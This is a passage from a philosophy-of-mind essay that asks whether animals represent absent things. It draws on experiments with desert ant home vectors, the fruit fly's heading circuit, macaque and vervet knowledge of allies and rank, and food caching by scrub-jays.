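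An ant will follow its home vector even when the nest is in front of it. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that when experimenters carry ants from a feeder to their own nest entrance, the ants run off in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. They do this despite the smell of the nest, the small landmarks around it and the nestmates going in and out. The vector returns to zero only when they go inside.

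Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, made ants run away from home by another method. They had homing ants follow a familiar landmark route from the feeder to the nest several times in a row. If the nest is 20 metres south of the feeder, the first run brings the home vector to zero. The second run adds another 20 metres south, so the home vector then points 20 metres north, away from the nest.

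### Biased sums and altered legs

In these experiments the ant's total is wrong because it has missed a movement or counted one too many. Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner found in 1988 that the ant also makes errors in adding the movements together. They trained ants to run to a feeder through two straight channels that met at an angle, then released them on open ground. The ants' heading deviated from the true direction by an amount that depended on the angle and the lengths of the channels.

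An approximate rule fitted these errors well across 1,412 measurements. Vickerstaff and Cheung (2012), in *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?*, trace the rule to the idea that the ant averages its headings, weighting each by the distance walked. Suppose an ant runs 10 metres east, turns 120 degrees left and runs another 5 metres. Its average heading is (10 × 0 + 5 × 120)/15, or 40 degrees north of east, but its actual direction from the nest is 30 degrees north of east. If it reverses the average to go home, it will set off 10 degrees wrong and cross its first leg a little over 2 metres from the nest. The published rule is more elaborate. It resembles the exact trigonometry, but uses simpler functions in place of the sine and cosine and adds a scaling factor.

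A rule that fits the ant's errors may not be the one its brain follows, because other models produce the same errors, as Vickerstaff and Cheung point out. They conclude that it will be difficult or impossible to work out the computation from behaviour alone, at least without also studying random errors. They also doubt that the ant stores its position as a distance r and an angle. If it did, a step of length Δs at an angle δ to the line from the nest would change the stored angle by about Δs sin δ/r, which becomes very large as r approaches zero. An ant searching for its nest repeatedly crosses the point where r is zero. Storing position as distances along fixed directions, such as x and y, avoids this problem.

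Wehner and his colleagues think that the bias may be useful because it takes the ant towards the first leg of its outward journey, where it is more likely to meet a route it knows by sight. If the vector evolved to bring ants back to a familiar route, then on a teleosemantic account it might be correct even when it misses the nest by 10 degrees. The displaced ant is a better example of error, because ants did not evolve to search 20 metres from home.

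To add up its steps, an ant must measure both direction and distance. It gets direction mainly from the sun and the polarised light of the sky. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf studied how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder and caught them there. They glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants as stilts and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They then put each ant, with a piece of food, into a parallel channel and recorded where it stopped running steadily and began to search back and forth.

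| Legs | Search began, when altered at the feeder | Search began, when altered before the outward trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | not applicable |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The figures are medians for groups of 25 ants. An ant on stilts overshoots because it takes as many strides home as it took on the way out, but each one is now longer. The right-hand column shows that the operation had not merely made the ants clumsy or over-vigorous. The researchers put the same ants back in the nest and tested them again when they next came to the feeder, on a later day. These ants had walked there on their altered legs, so their strides were equally long in both directions, and they searched in the right place.

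Stilts lengthened the ants' strides by only about 14 per cent, too little to explain an overshoot of 50 per cent. The researchers got close to the observed distance by assuming that the ants would have run much faster on stilts without the weight of the glue and bristles. In a follow-up, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), ants with altered legs again misjudged distance, and the measurements indicated that the odometer does more than count steps, taking account of both stride length and walking speed.

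The ant also seems to allow for its own inaccuracy. When it has run the full distance without finding the nest, it walks in widening loops that keep returning to the predicted spot. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* reports that the search is wider after longer trips, which accumulate more error. However, the ant would not need a separate estimate of uncertainty to do this, since the distance walked could set the size of the loops directly.

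### The compass in a fly's brain

Researchers can watch one part of such a running total, the animal's heading, in the brain of a fruit fly. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman held flies' heads still under a microscope while the flies walked on a ball inside a virtual scene. They imaged neurons whose branches fill the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the central complex. Klein and Barron partly base their case for insect experience on this region. The activity peaked at one place on the ring, and this peak, or "bump", moved round it as the fly turned. The bump followed landmarks when there were any and the fly's own movements in darkness.

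The place on the ring that corresponds to a given direction varies from fly to fly, and the bump does not point north. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* therefore calls the ring a compass only in the sense that each neuron's activity corresponds to the same direction in the surroundings throughout the behaviour. Neighbouring places on the ring still correspond to neighbouring directions, so the ring has the structural resemblance that Gładziejewski requires.

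Theorists had long proposed a circuit of this kind, called a ring attractor. Each neuron excites its near neighbours, and activity anywhere on the ring inhibits the rest, so a single bump sustains itself and suppresses rivals. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how other neurons, which carry the fly's turning speed, push the bump round. In effect the circuit computes

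bump angle = starting angle + Σ (turning speed × time)

and any error in the turning speed accumulates. If the signal is 5 per cent too strong, the bump will be 18 degrees out after one full turn in the dark.

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used a laser to move the bump. They bred flies whose compass neurons responded to the laser light, and lit up a chosen part of the ring while the tethered flies were flying. A new bump formed there and the old one faded. When the laser went off, the new bump settled at a natural strength and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring.

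The bump persists in darkness, so it can run offline, without input from the landmarks that set it. But some nematodes also hold a course for tens of minutes without any cue, and nothing suggests that the state responsible represents a direction. The walking fly's bump is a better candidate for a representation because the fly's turns keep updating it in the dark. Kim and colleagues found that in tethered flight the bump persisted but on average did not follow the fly's turns, perhaps because tethering deprives the fly of feedback from its halteres, the small organs that sense rotation. In that condition, the bump soon carries little information about the fly's heading.

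If the bump drifts 30 degrees while the fly faces the same way, it no longer matches the fly's heading. This mismatch is an error only if the bump's function is to match the heading; otherwise it is just a change of state. One reason to think the bump has this function is that visible landmarks realign it. When Kim's team abruptly shifted the visual scene, the bump moved to the new position, usually sliding there after a small shift and more often jumping after a large one. The bump's gradual drift in the dark also helped to identify the circuit, because if the neurons had simply competed until one group won, the bump should sometimes have vanished or jumped to a distant place.

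The artificial bump shows that these neurons help to maintain the heading signal, which imaging alone could not show. If they only mirrored a heading kept by another circuit, the natural bump should have returned as soon as the laser went off. Kim and his colleagues conclude that the neurons encode an "abstract internal representation" of heading. However, forming the artificial bump did not significantly perturb the flies' behaviour, so the experiment did not establish that flies *steer* by the bump, which Haugeland and Gładziejewski would both require. Testing this requires shifting the bump while a fly is holding a course. A fly that steers by the bump should turn until the bump is back where it was. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes neurons that could produce this turn. Some appear to encode the direction the fly wants to go, and they adjust pairs of steering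 neurons according to how that direction differs from the current heading.

### What the wiring diagrams add

Connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their connections, help show where the fly's compass gets its information. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, from 2026, covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It shows that a particular neuron ascending from the cord connects strongly, in two steps, to the neurons that carry the estimate of turning speed. Signals from the body could use this route to update the compass in the dark.

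A wiring diagram does not show how strong every connection is when the circuit is active, which has limited attempts to simulate a working compass from it. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports a simulation of 1,041 real central-complex neurons. The simulated bump followed a rotating visual cue almost perfectly, but it never kept its heading in darkness or added up turns in any of about 1,500 settings of the connection strengths. A shuffled version of the wiring failed in the same way, and the researchers attribute the failure to their simplified model neurons rather than the connectome. The simulation gives no reason to doubt the fly's compass, but it illustrates that following a visible cue is much easier than keeping track of a direction without one.

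*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that differences between reconstructions of the wiring can be as large as those between individual flies, and large enough to make trained models of the circuit fail. For now, the best evidence that the bump persists and can be wrong comes from recording and moving it in living flies.

The fly's compass supplies only a direction, whereas an ant's home vector also needs a distance. Still, flies seem to use remembered directions to reach things they have lost. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, let flies explore a virtual corridor of attractive odour. The flies followed its edge, repeatedly leaving the odour and then making directed returns to the boundary. These returns differ from a hungry worm's local search, which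 only keeps the worm nearby.

### Whether the home vector is about the nest

The displaced ant's state is false if it means that the nest is 50 metres to the south-west. But perhaps it is only an instruction to run 50 metres south-west and then search. In that case the ant followed the instruction perfectly, and the mistake exists only in the observer's interpretation. A still more deflationary reading denies that the state has any content, even as an instruction, and treats the vector as a quantity that drives the legs until it reaches zero.

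The psychologist Randy Gallistel holds that the vector is about the nest. In 1990, as Vickerstaff and Cheung recount, he asked whether the animal represents its position relative to the nest on a rectangular grid or as a distance and an angle, which assumes that it represents its position somehow. *Computation and cognitive maps* summarises the larger argument he builds on this: path integration in desert ants is evidence that their brains represent metric space, the space of distances and angles, and this in turn is evidence that brains compute with symbols, as classical computers do. One can accept that the ants' brains represent metric space without accepting that brains compute with symbols. Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, argues that a network model without classical symbols can meet the challenges that Gallistel set for such models.

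There is good reason to accept Gallistel's first step. The ant gets home only if the quantities it adds are proportional to real distances and its angles match real directions. The relation between its inner state and the position of the nest therefore explains its success, much as the shape of the groove explained why Gładziejewski's car stayed on the track.

Tyler Burge disagrees, and Lande (2017), in *O Ant, Where Art Thou?*, explains why with a story about getting lost in a large shop as a child. Lande walked in a straight line to a wall and followed it round to the entrance, a reliable method that required no idea of where the entrance was. As Lande paraphrases Burge, the ant is in a similar position. It keeps track of something like the total stress on its joints and the pattern of polarised light on its eyes. To go home, it turns until the pattern is right, walks until its joints have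 had enough stress, and then circles. The general principle behind this view, as Schwarz summarises it in *Review of Tyler Burge*, is that representation is more than carrying information, and that its most basic form is perception, which attributes properties to things in the environment.

The lost child is an imperfect comparison because the ant's home vector varies with the position of the nest, while nothing in the child's head varied with the position of the entrance. Burge can accept this and still say that the vector merely carries information. The question is then whether the vector varies with what happens at the ant's joints and eyes or with something further out in the world.

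Journeys over hills help to answer this question. Suppose an ant walks 8 metres over a series of ridges that cover only 5 metres of ground, and then returns across flat ground. If it walked until its joints had been stressed as much as on the way out, it should overshoot by about 3 metres. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that the path integrator remains accurate after such journeys, so the home vector reflects ground distance rather than distance walked. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes two odometers, one based on strides and the other on the movement of the ground's image across the eyes. Voegeli and colleagues add that the ant can get direction from the earth's magnetic field and the wind as well as from the sky.

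The ant's internal state tracks ground distance even over hills, and several senses can set it. This looks rather like the constancies that Burge himself treats as the mark of perception. He could reply that a fixed correction for slope only improves a sensory signal, without the ant representing anything. The ants on stilts give this reply some support, since they did not correct for a change in leg length that no ant would normally meet. Even so, "joint stress" no longer adequately describes what the ant keeps track of.

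The instruction reading less easily explains what ants do with the vector after they get home. Collett, Collett and Wehner found in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants* that ants also use path integration to return to a place where they have found food. To do so, an ant must recall an earlier total and compare it with the current one. According to Voegeli and colleagues, ants can retrieve such a food vector days later, and it is always the exact reverse of the home vector.

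Voegeli and her colleagues also tested whether ants could use two food vectors to take a route they had never walked. They trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 metres away and 45 degrees to one side. The ants travelled in channels that hid everything but a strip of sky. When an ant later arrived at A, the food was gone and a new channel was open, running past A towards B on one side and away from it on the other. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side. Among ants that knew only feeder A, eight turned on one side and nine on the other. The narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's sense of direction by a known amount that depends on the time of day. The ants' searches peaked closer to where the distorted compass would have put B than to B's real position.

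An instruction to the legs could not easily do all this. The stored vector is close to what Sterelny calls a decoupled representation, because it controls no movement while the ant is in the nest and can later guide a journey from a place where the ant has never used it before. Another experiment that Voegeli and colleagues describe is evidence against the idea that ants store a separate instruction for each journey. Researchers repeatedly moved ants a short way from the feeder before letting them go home. The ants gradually shifted their home vector by some angle, though never enough to run directly to the nest. Their food vector shifted by the same angle, which made their outward journeys less accurate. Separate instructions would not have shifted together. The shift also suggests that a failed journey can change the vector, which is some evidence of the error detection that Bickhard requires.

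Some of the opposition to representations in insects concerns maps rather than vectors. Wehner and his colleagues compared the "representational paradigm" with Ptolemy's epicycles, which described the planets' movements well but obscured what was going on. They mainly opposed the idea that insects have a mental version of a topographic map, and in the same paper they credit ants with an "internal representation" of the pattern of polarised light in the sky. *Computation and cognitive maps* also rejects a metric map, because ants violate assumptions such as symmetry, which means that the way from A to B matches the way back. It proposes a "cognitive graph", a looser arrangement of places and the links between them. At least some of the asymmetry may come from ants' visual memories of a route, which Voegeli and colleagues say work in only one direction, whereas the vectors are reversible.

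Dhein (2023) lists the philosopher Michael Rescorla among the commentators who imply that confusion over definitions prolongs the dispute about insect maps. Dhein replies that the rival research groups largely agree on what a map would be but disagree about whether insects combine what they learn into a map. This seems right for maps, but Gallistel and Burge could accept the results of every experiment on the home vector and still disagree about how much a state must do to be about the nest.

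The way researchers talk about ants cannot settle that disagreement. Dhein (2020), in *What Makes Neurophysiology Meaningful?*, finds that researchers attribute content to behaviour that reliably achieves a difficult goal, an inference Burge rejects. The Daily Ant's *How Ants Can Help Solve the Mystery of Intentionality* (2018) argues that the way researchers talk does not quite fit Millikan's teleosemantics either.

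Even if the home vector represents the nest, it may represent little else. Voegeli and her colleagues suggest surrounding two feeders with distinctive landmarks, then taking ants that are about to leave the nest and carrying them to one of the feeders. These ants have a home vector of zero, so to run straight to the other feeder they would have to know where it lies relative to the first. Preliminary experiments of this kind have had negative results. So far, the nest is the only familiar place to which ants are known to anchor their vectors.

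## Macaques that avoid rivals with absent allies

What a macaque can safely do depends partly on how the other monkeys in its group relate to one another. Support from a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support the monkeys that groom her. A macaque therefore does well to avoid fighting a rival that it has seen grooming her. According to Clark and Toribio, macaques often do avoid such rivals, and continue to do so long after the grooming has ended. They used macaques as an example in 1994, when they introduced the idea of a representation-hungry task, one that concerns something absent or something with no single usable signal.

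Other research supports the premise that monkeys gain allies by grooming them. Live Science's *Sucking Up* reports Schino's finding that a monkey choosing sides in a fight tends to back whichever opponent has groomed it more often. Macaques and baboons did this more than monkeys from Central and South America.

The macaque can see its rival, unlike the leopard behind the bush. But the grooming is over, the female may be out of sight, and she would support the rival only in a fight that has not started. If the macaque backs off, it does not find out whether she would have joined in. This is hard to reconcile with Bickhard's view that representation requires some way of detecting error, although the macaque might still learn something by watching the rival fight another animal.

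### The representation-hungry challenge

Clark and Toribio were replying to critics who thought cognitive science could do without representations altogether. These critics pointed to mobile robots like Brooks's and to devices like the Watt governor. Clark and Toribio accept that such systems work without representations, but only because the world supplies a signal that can drive the behaviour directly. The robot senses the obstacle it has to avoid, and the engine turns the governor's spindle. The success of these systems therefore does not show that a system could do without representations in a task that offers no such signal.

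A target is absent, in Clark and Toribio's sense, if it gives off no signal that the animal can use. Past grooming and tomorrow's coffee are both absent. A target is abstract if its signals are too varied or too confusing to drive behaviour directly. Their example is the class of things that belong to the pope. A ring and a robe look different, and nothing in their appearance marks them as his. They suggest that a system that responds to such a class must first bring the different inputs together in one inner state and then act on that state. The macaque's problem may involve both kinds of target, since the grooming is over and high rank could show in many ways.

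Facchin stresses that this is an empirical challenge, not a proof. The need for representations, here of rank and past grooming, is only *prima facie*. Clark and Toribio object that the critics generalise to all cognition from tasks of one convenient kind. Someone could answer them by explaining a representation-hungry task without representations, or by showing that such tasks are not special.

### A detour round a missing sideboard

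Degenaar and Myin take the second course. They imagine a woman who has had to walk round a sideboard at home for years. After someone takes it away, she still walks in the same curve, perhaps because the lights are off and she hasn't noticed. If she needed a representation to walk round the sideboard before, she presumably still uses one. If she didn't, it would be odd to say that she acquired one when the sideboard was removed, since its absence makes no difference to how she produces the curve.

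One could object that her habit normally concerns a sideboard that is really there. Degenaar and Myin therefore turn to visual imagery, which normally concerns absent things. Picturing something involves many of the same brain areas as seeing. People who picture an object also tend to make some of the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. Imagining may thus partly repeat seeing. If seeing requires representations, then imagining does too, but if seeing is active exploration without representations, repeating part of that exploration need not introduce any. This is why they think the case of the absent depends on whether simpler cognition is representational.

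They treat abstract properties such as rank in a similar way. Pushing a small piece of iron, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it can all produce the same movement, but the movement doesn't represent these causes. An inner state therefore doesn't represent high rank just because many different signs of rank can produce it. This is right but incomplete, because Clark and Toribio also expect the inner state to guide further behaviour, which the movement of the iron does not.

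Degenaar and Myin make a good case that absence does not by itself turn an inner state into a representation. They also warn against settling the question by definition. If we define every capacity for dealing with absent things, and every inner state that serves it, as representational, no discovery about the brain could count for or against representations. However, they attack the thesis that absence makes representations necessary, which is stronger than what Clark and Toribio claimed.

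The macaque also differs from the woman in the hallway in that it changes its behaviour because of something it saw, whereas she does the same thing before and after the change. Suppose two macaques of equal rank and strength meet the same rival in the same clearing, and only one of them has seen him groom the female. If only that one retreats, what the two can see, hear and smell now does not explain the difference. The explanation must include something that the retreating macaque has retained. This might be a fact about an alliance, or the macaque might simply have become wary of that rival, as the antelope might become wary of a bush. The absence of the grooming is a reason to look for the cause inside the monkey, but it does not show what kind of cause it is.

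### A watch, a train and a childhood home

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, try to explain how an agent could deal with absent things without using representations. They start from affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer to creatures with the right abilities. A chair affords sitting to someone who can sit. They describe cognition as responding skilfully to many affordances at once, and remembering and planning as more elaborate versions of this skill. In their view, even a bacterium searching for sugar relates to something beyond its present location, and more complex creatures can relate to things further away in space and time.

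Their clearest example is someone who has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. The train is on the other side of town and will not leave for hours, but the person catches it by looking at a watch, leaving the office at a certain time, locking the door and taking the usual route to the station. Each action responds to something at hand, and the longer activity of getting home constrains these shorter ones. The example shows how much of a plan can depend on the surroundings. Still, a watch showing five o'clock is a reason to leave only for someone who has retained something about the train, or at least a habit of leaving then.

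Kiverstein and Rietveld also discuss a harder example, in which the philosopher Shapiro imagines revisiting his 1970s childhood home in New Jersey, down to the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. They suggest that he re-enacts his earlier perception by putting himself into the states of readiness that would have suited the room, without making the movements. Since they think perceiving has no representational content, they conclude this re-enactment has none either. Critics reply that he would need an inner model of the house to guide the re-enactment. Kiverstein and Rietveld answer that the systematic match usually attributed to such a model holds between patterns of readiness and the affordances of the surroundings.

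This answer seems to bring back the representations that Kiverstein and Rietveld wanted to do without. The house is far away, so the patterns of readiness have to occur without it. If these patterns match the house's layout and guide what Shapiro writes about it, they meet most of Gładziejewski's conditions for a representation. Kiverstein and Rietveld define representations as states that function as stand-ins and can be wrong, as when someone remembers green walls as blue. Shapiro's re-enactment could surely be wrong in that way, so they may have described how a stand-in works without showing that he has none.

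It is also unclear how to extend the proposal to macaques, which have no watches or timetables. An explanation would have to include how seeing the grooming changed the macaque. Saying that the rival used to afford fighting and now affords retreat only describes the change in the macaque's behaviour. Kiverstein and Rietveld present their framework as a start rather than a complete account.

### Whether the surroundings supply the information

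Facchin challenges a premise that he thinks Clark and Toribio took for granted, which he calls the informational unavailability presupposition. It holds that, in general, when a target is absent or abstract and so does not directly provide the information an agent needs, the environment does not provide that information either. The conclusion that an animal needs an inner source of information depends on this premise, because the animal's surroundings may still supply information about an absent thing.

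He thinks this is usually false. A woman named Benedetta lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She can't see it from the airport and has no mental map of the city, but she gets there by following signs, consulting metro maps, using her phone or asking people. Similarly, bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make so that they don't have to remember it.

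Facchin gives examples from simpler systems to show that the point does not depend on human inventions. Many wasps chemically mark places they have searched and can later check for the mark. Some robots with no memory store learn to solve T-shaped mazes because their position relative to the walls preserves the information they need. He also cites jumping spiders that scan their routes and bacteria that use one condition as a cue to the next.

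His best example of an abstract target is a small artificial network that distinguishes mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No one feature of an echo identifies a mine. But the network has no hidden layer, meaning no units between its inputs and its output, and in essence it calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on describe the echo, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that the network has learned. The score determines whether it classifies the object as a mine or a rock, and it is usually right. A varied and confusing signal can therefore be enough, without an inner state that first collects the different kinds of mine echo under one heading. One might say that the weights represent what mines sound like. Facchin replies that they do not change with the object being classified, and that each weight contributes to recognising many objects, so no weight corresponds to any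 one of them.

Facchin proposes a rival account of the macaques' behaviour, based on what they can see. Monkeys on good terms tend to forage and sleep near one another, and grooming also brings them together. Dominant monkeys often signal their rank in clear, stereotyped ways, some obvious enough for untrained people to notice. A macaque could therefore see which monkeys are dominant and come to associate a lower-ranking monkey with a dominant one because it often sees them together. Facchin appeals to Morgan's canon to support this associative account.

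Information in the environment is useful to an animal only if it is available when the animal has to act. Benedetta meets each sign when she needs it, and a wasp finds its mark where it left it. But if a macaque meets the rival alone at a fruit tree while the female is out of sight, it cannot see the two together. It can use its association between them only because it has retained the effect of seeing them together before. Facchin's account of the macaques therefore no longer relies on the surroundings to supply the information on this occasion. It becomes an account of what the macaque has retained, and competes with Clark and Toribio's account of the same thing. The spiders raise a similar problem, because they get their information on top of the tower but have to use it after climbing down.

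Facchin says he is denying only that environments are generally poor in information. He sets aside dreaming, in which a person gathers hardly any information from outside, because people do not typically think in such a passive way. He treats a memory that comes without any outside trigger similarly. But Clark and Toribio's opponents hold that no cognition involves representations, a view Facchin says he is not defending, and a few exceptions would refute them. Even if he is right about most environments, the challenge remains for any task in which an animal has to manage without such information from its environment.

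Facchin's second argument would apply even if the presupposition were true. Defenders of representation usually say that the eye receives ambiguous input. A sphere of radius r at distance d, for instance, casts the same image as one of radius 2r at distance 2d. They also say that signals from a moving limb reach the brain too late to control the movement. By these standards, the objects we see are abstract and our own moving bodies are absent, so even ordinary perception and movement are representation-hungry. Yet Clark and Toribio concede that robots can perceive and move without representations. Facchin concludes that defenders of representation must accept that their opponents have already met the challenge.

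This follows only if the robots face the same problems we do. A robot that turns away from anything too close does not have to work out how big the thing is, and a slow robot can wait for feedback from its wheels. One can accept that such a robot has no representations and still doubt that it explains how people see spheres. The argument is more effective against a loose use of "absent". If a late signal is enough to make something absent, then almost everything an animal deals with is absent, and the ally's absence does not set the macaque's case apart.

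### Playing monkeys a fight between others

Experiments with recorded calls can remove the visible cues on which Facchin relies. Whitehouse and Meunier (2020), in *An understanding of third-party friendships in a tolerant macaque*, studied a group of Tonkean macaques near Strasbourg. They recorded which of the 19 adults spent time within two metres of one another, and counted pairs with high scores as friends. They then overlaid calls that two females had given in separate conflicts, so that the two seemed to be fighting each other. When a macaque was more than 30 metres from the group and could not see either female, they played the recording from a hidden speaker and measured how long the macaque looked towards the speaker over the next 30 seconds.

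| Who seemed to be fighting | The two were friends | The two were not friends |
|---|---|---|
| A friend of the listener and another female | 9.49 s | 4.30 s |
| Two females who were not the listener's friends | 7.93 s | 5.41 s |

The top row gives averages for 16 listeners, and the difference is statistically significant. The difference in the bottom row is not significant, but only nine monkeys took part in that comparison. Across all 82 trials, listeners looked longer when the two callers were closer friends. Neither kinship nor difference in rank between the callers had a detectable effect.

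The calls came from separate conflicts, so the listener could at most recognise the two females by their voices and could not have learned from the sound that they were friends. It must have retained something from earlier that made a fight between these two more interesting than a fight between others. It may well have learned this from seeing them close together, as Facchin suggests, but they were not together in front of it when it heard the calls.

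Whitehouse and Meunier point out that sociable monkeys tend to be friends with other sociable monkeys. A listener might therefore know only how central each individual is to the group, not who its friends are, and pay more attention when two central ones fight. This would be much less to remember, because 19 adults form 171 different pairs. The listener would still have remembered something about each caller and used it when neither was in view.

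Evidence about rank comes from vervet monkeys, African relatives of the macaques. Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013), in *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, tested 16 wild females in South Africa. Each heard two recordings at least a day apart. In one, a dominant female seemed to threaten a subordinate, which then gave a distress call. In the other, a subordinate seemed to threaten a dominant female. The callers were out of sight and at least 30 metres away. The listeners looked towards the loudspeaker for an average of 4.25 seconds when the usual rank order was reversed and 2.61 seconds when it was kept (p = 0.039).

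The listeners may have been reacting only to a rare sound, since high-ranking females seldom give distress calls. Borgeaud and colleagues consider this unlikely, because listeners did not look for longer when the victim ranked higher. However, the aggressors also differed between recordings. The top-ranking female, for example, heard the third-ranking female threaten the fifth in the normal recording, and the sixth threaten the fourth in the reversed one. Threats from the sixth-ranking female may be rarer than threats from the third. An earlier experiment with baboons provides some evidence against the rarity explanation. Listeners paid little attention when researchers added a call from a female that outranked both of the others, which could explain the dominant one's distress. A rare call should have attracted them whether or not another call explained it.

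If the vervets do know the hierarchy, an associative account could explain how. They might learn a value for each female from the fights they see her win and lose, and look longer when they hear a low-value female threaten a high-value one. Ten females form 45 pairs, but ten values would be enough to predict the winner in every pair. These values would also seem to represent the hierarchy, because each would correspond to one female, their order would match the order of the ranks, and together they would form the kind of systematic family that Haugeland requires. Facchin denied that the sonar network's weights were representations partly because they did not correspond one-to-one to things in the world. Separate values for each monkey would correspond in this way, unless the brain spreads them over shared connections as the sonar network does.

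These experiments measured only how long monkeys looked, but other research suggests that monkeys and apes also act on what they know about rank. Whitehouse and Meunier cite a finding that Japanese macaques in a fight seek help from monkeys that outrank their opponent. Borgeaud and colleagues cite evidence that chimpanzees under attack exaggerate their screams if a bystander outranks the attacker. But a macaque could choose suitable allies just by always turning to the highest-ranking monkey nearby. The helper is also present in these cases, whereas in Clark and Toribio's example she may be elsewhere.

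### If the absent ally lost her rank

One could test what a macaque has retained about a rival by making the rival's ally seem to lose status. Suppose a macaque has learned to avoid a rival that grooms the second-ranking female. Over several days, with both of them out of sight, experimenters play the macaque recordings in which she seems to lose fights to much lower-ranking females. The macaque then meets the rival alone. If it has retained whose support he can expect and, separately, how much her support helps him, it should be more willing to stand its ground at this first meeting. If it has only become wary of him, the recordings should make no difference, and it should keep avoiding him until it learns from further encounters that he has become easier to beat.

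Other macaques should hear recordings in which a different high-ranking female loses, in case hearing repeated upsets makes monkeys bolder in general. The experimenters would also have to check that the listeners believed the recordings, for instance by observing whether they began to challenge the female they had heard losing.

An associative account could still explain a positive result with two links, one from the rival to the female and another from the female to her current rank. But those links would work only if the sight of the rival activated a state connected with one particular female, and her latest known rank affected whether the macaque fought. The macaque would then be using a state about an absent monkey to decide whether to fight the rival. That state could be wrong, as it would be here if the female had in fact lost no fights.

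## Jays and ravens that prepare for later needs

If a macaque represents its rival's absent ally, the representation is probably what Gärdenfors calls "cued", because the sight of the rival triggers it. In his example, a chimpanzee preparing a twig away from the termite hill seems to have a "detached" representation, which needs no such trigger.

The chimpanzee is presumably hungry the whole time, though, and hunger could keep it working. Preparing for a hunger that has not yet begun would be more impressive. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as the claim that nonhuman animals cannot anticipate an event and act suitably for it if it would satisfy a need they do not currently have.

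A squirrel storing nuts is acting on a present urge to gather, so it is not a counterexample. In a proper test, the animal should have little appetite for the food when it prepares but want it later. Its preparations should depend on what it has learned about the future, so that an inherited routine cannot explain them. It should also have had no earlier reward for the same action, or it might be repeating what worked. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes a demanding version, the psychologist Endel Tulving's "spoon test". An animal that has seen a certain apparatus must later pick out the right tool in a different place and keep it in case the apparatus becomes available again.

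Much of the evidence comes from the crow family, and no experiment easily meets every condition. Jays hide food without training, but an inherited rule might determine where they hide it. Ravens do not habitually use tools, so instinct is unlikely to explain what they do with one. However, they must first be trained, and during training the tool becomes associated with reward.

### What jays remember about buried food

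In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let California scrub-jays hide wax worms, which they prefer to peanuts, on one side of a tray and the nuts on the other. The birds got the tray back after 4 or 124 hours. The delays differed by exactly five days, so the time of day could not explain a difference in behaviour.

One group of jays had learned that worms rot. They searched mainly for worms after 4 hours and mainly for peanuts after 124 hours. Another group, which had only ever found fresh worms, looked for worms after both delays. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, notes that the experimenters emptied the trays before the test, so the birds could not smell the food or see signs of it. If a jay represented worms as being in a certain spot, that representation was false but still guided its search.

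The jays may have been deterred by a faint memory of hiding the worms, without registering how long ago they had hidden them. However, *Why might animals remember?* cites a later experiment in which jays learned to search for worms after a long interval but not after a short one, so a faint memory does not automatically deter a jay. A jay could have learned to use the faintness of its memory to judge how much time had passed, but it would then have retained information about when it hid the food.

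An experiment published by Clayton, Yu and Dickinson in 2003 is harder to explain by an attraction to particular places. Jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. On the fourth day they got the first tray back and found that the crickets had decayed, although crickets of that age had been fresh in earlier trials. On the fifth day they found the same in the second tray. When they got the third tray on the sixth day, they searched less for crickets than for peanuts. They had not visited that tray since filling it, so they must have combined what they remembered about it with what they later learned about crickets. Even if they had stopped wanting crickets altogether, they still had to remember which half of the tray held them.

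Zentall argues that remembering what, where and when is not the same as remembering an episode. He knows that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776, but he does not remember the event. A jay might likewise know that there are old worms in a tray without remembering how it buried them. Zentall prefers to ask animals an unexpected question about something they had no reason to memorise. In one experiment, pigeons first learned to choose a red or a green light according to which side they had just pecked. They then learned a separate task in which the side did not matter. When the red and green lights unexpectedly appeared during that task, the pigeons chose the correct colour for the side they had just pecked more than 71 per cent of the time. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* reports that jays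 can also use information they had no reason to memorise.

### Hiding food where breakfast will be missing

*Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues, 2007) tested whether jays would store food for the next morning. Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reports that eight birds took part. On six consecutive mornings, each bird spent time in one of two compartments, alternating between them. One always had food during the first two hours, and the other never did. On the sixth evening, the birds could hide pine nuts in both compartments for the first time. They hid more in the one where they had gone without breakfast.

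In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different breakfast, and the jays hid in each one the food they had not been given there. Neither result could come from repeating a choice that had worked before, because the birds had only one chance to hide food and had never recovered any from these compartments.

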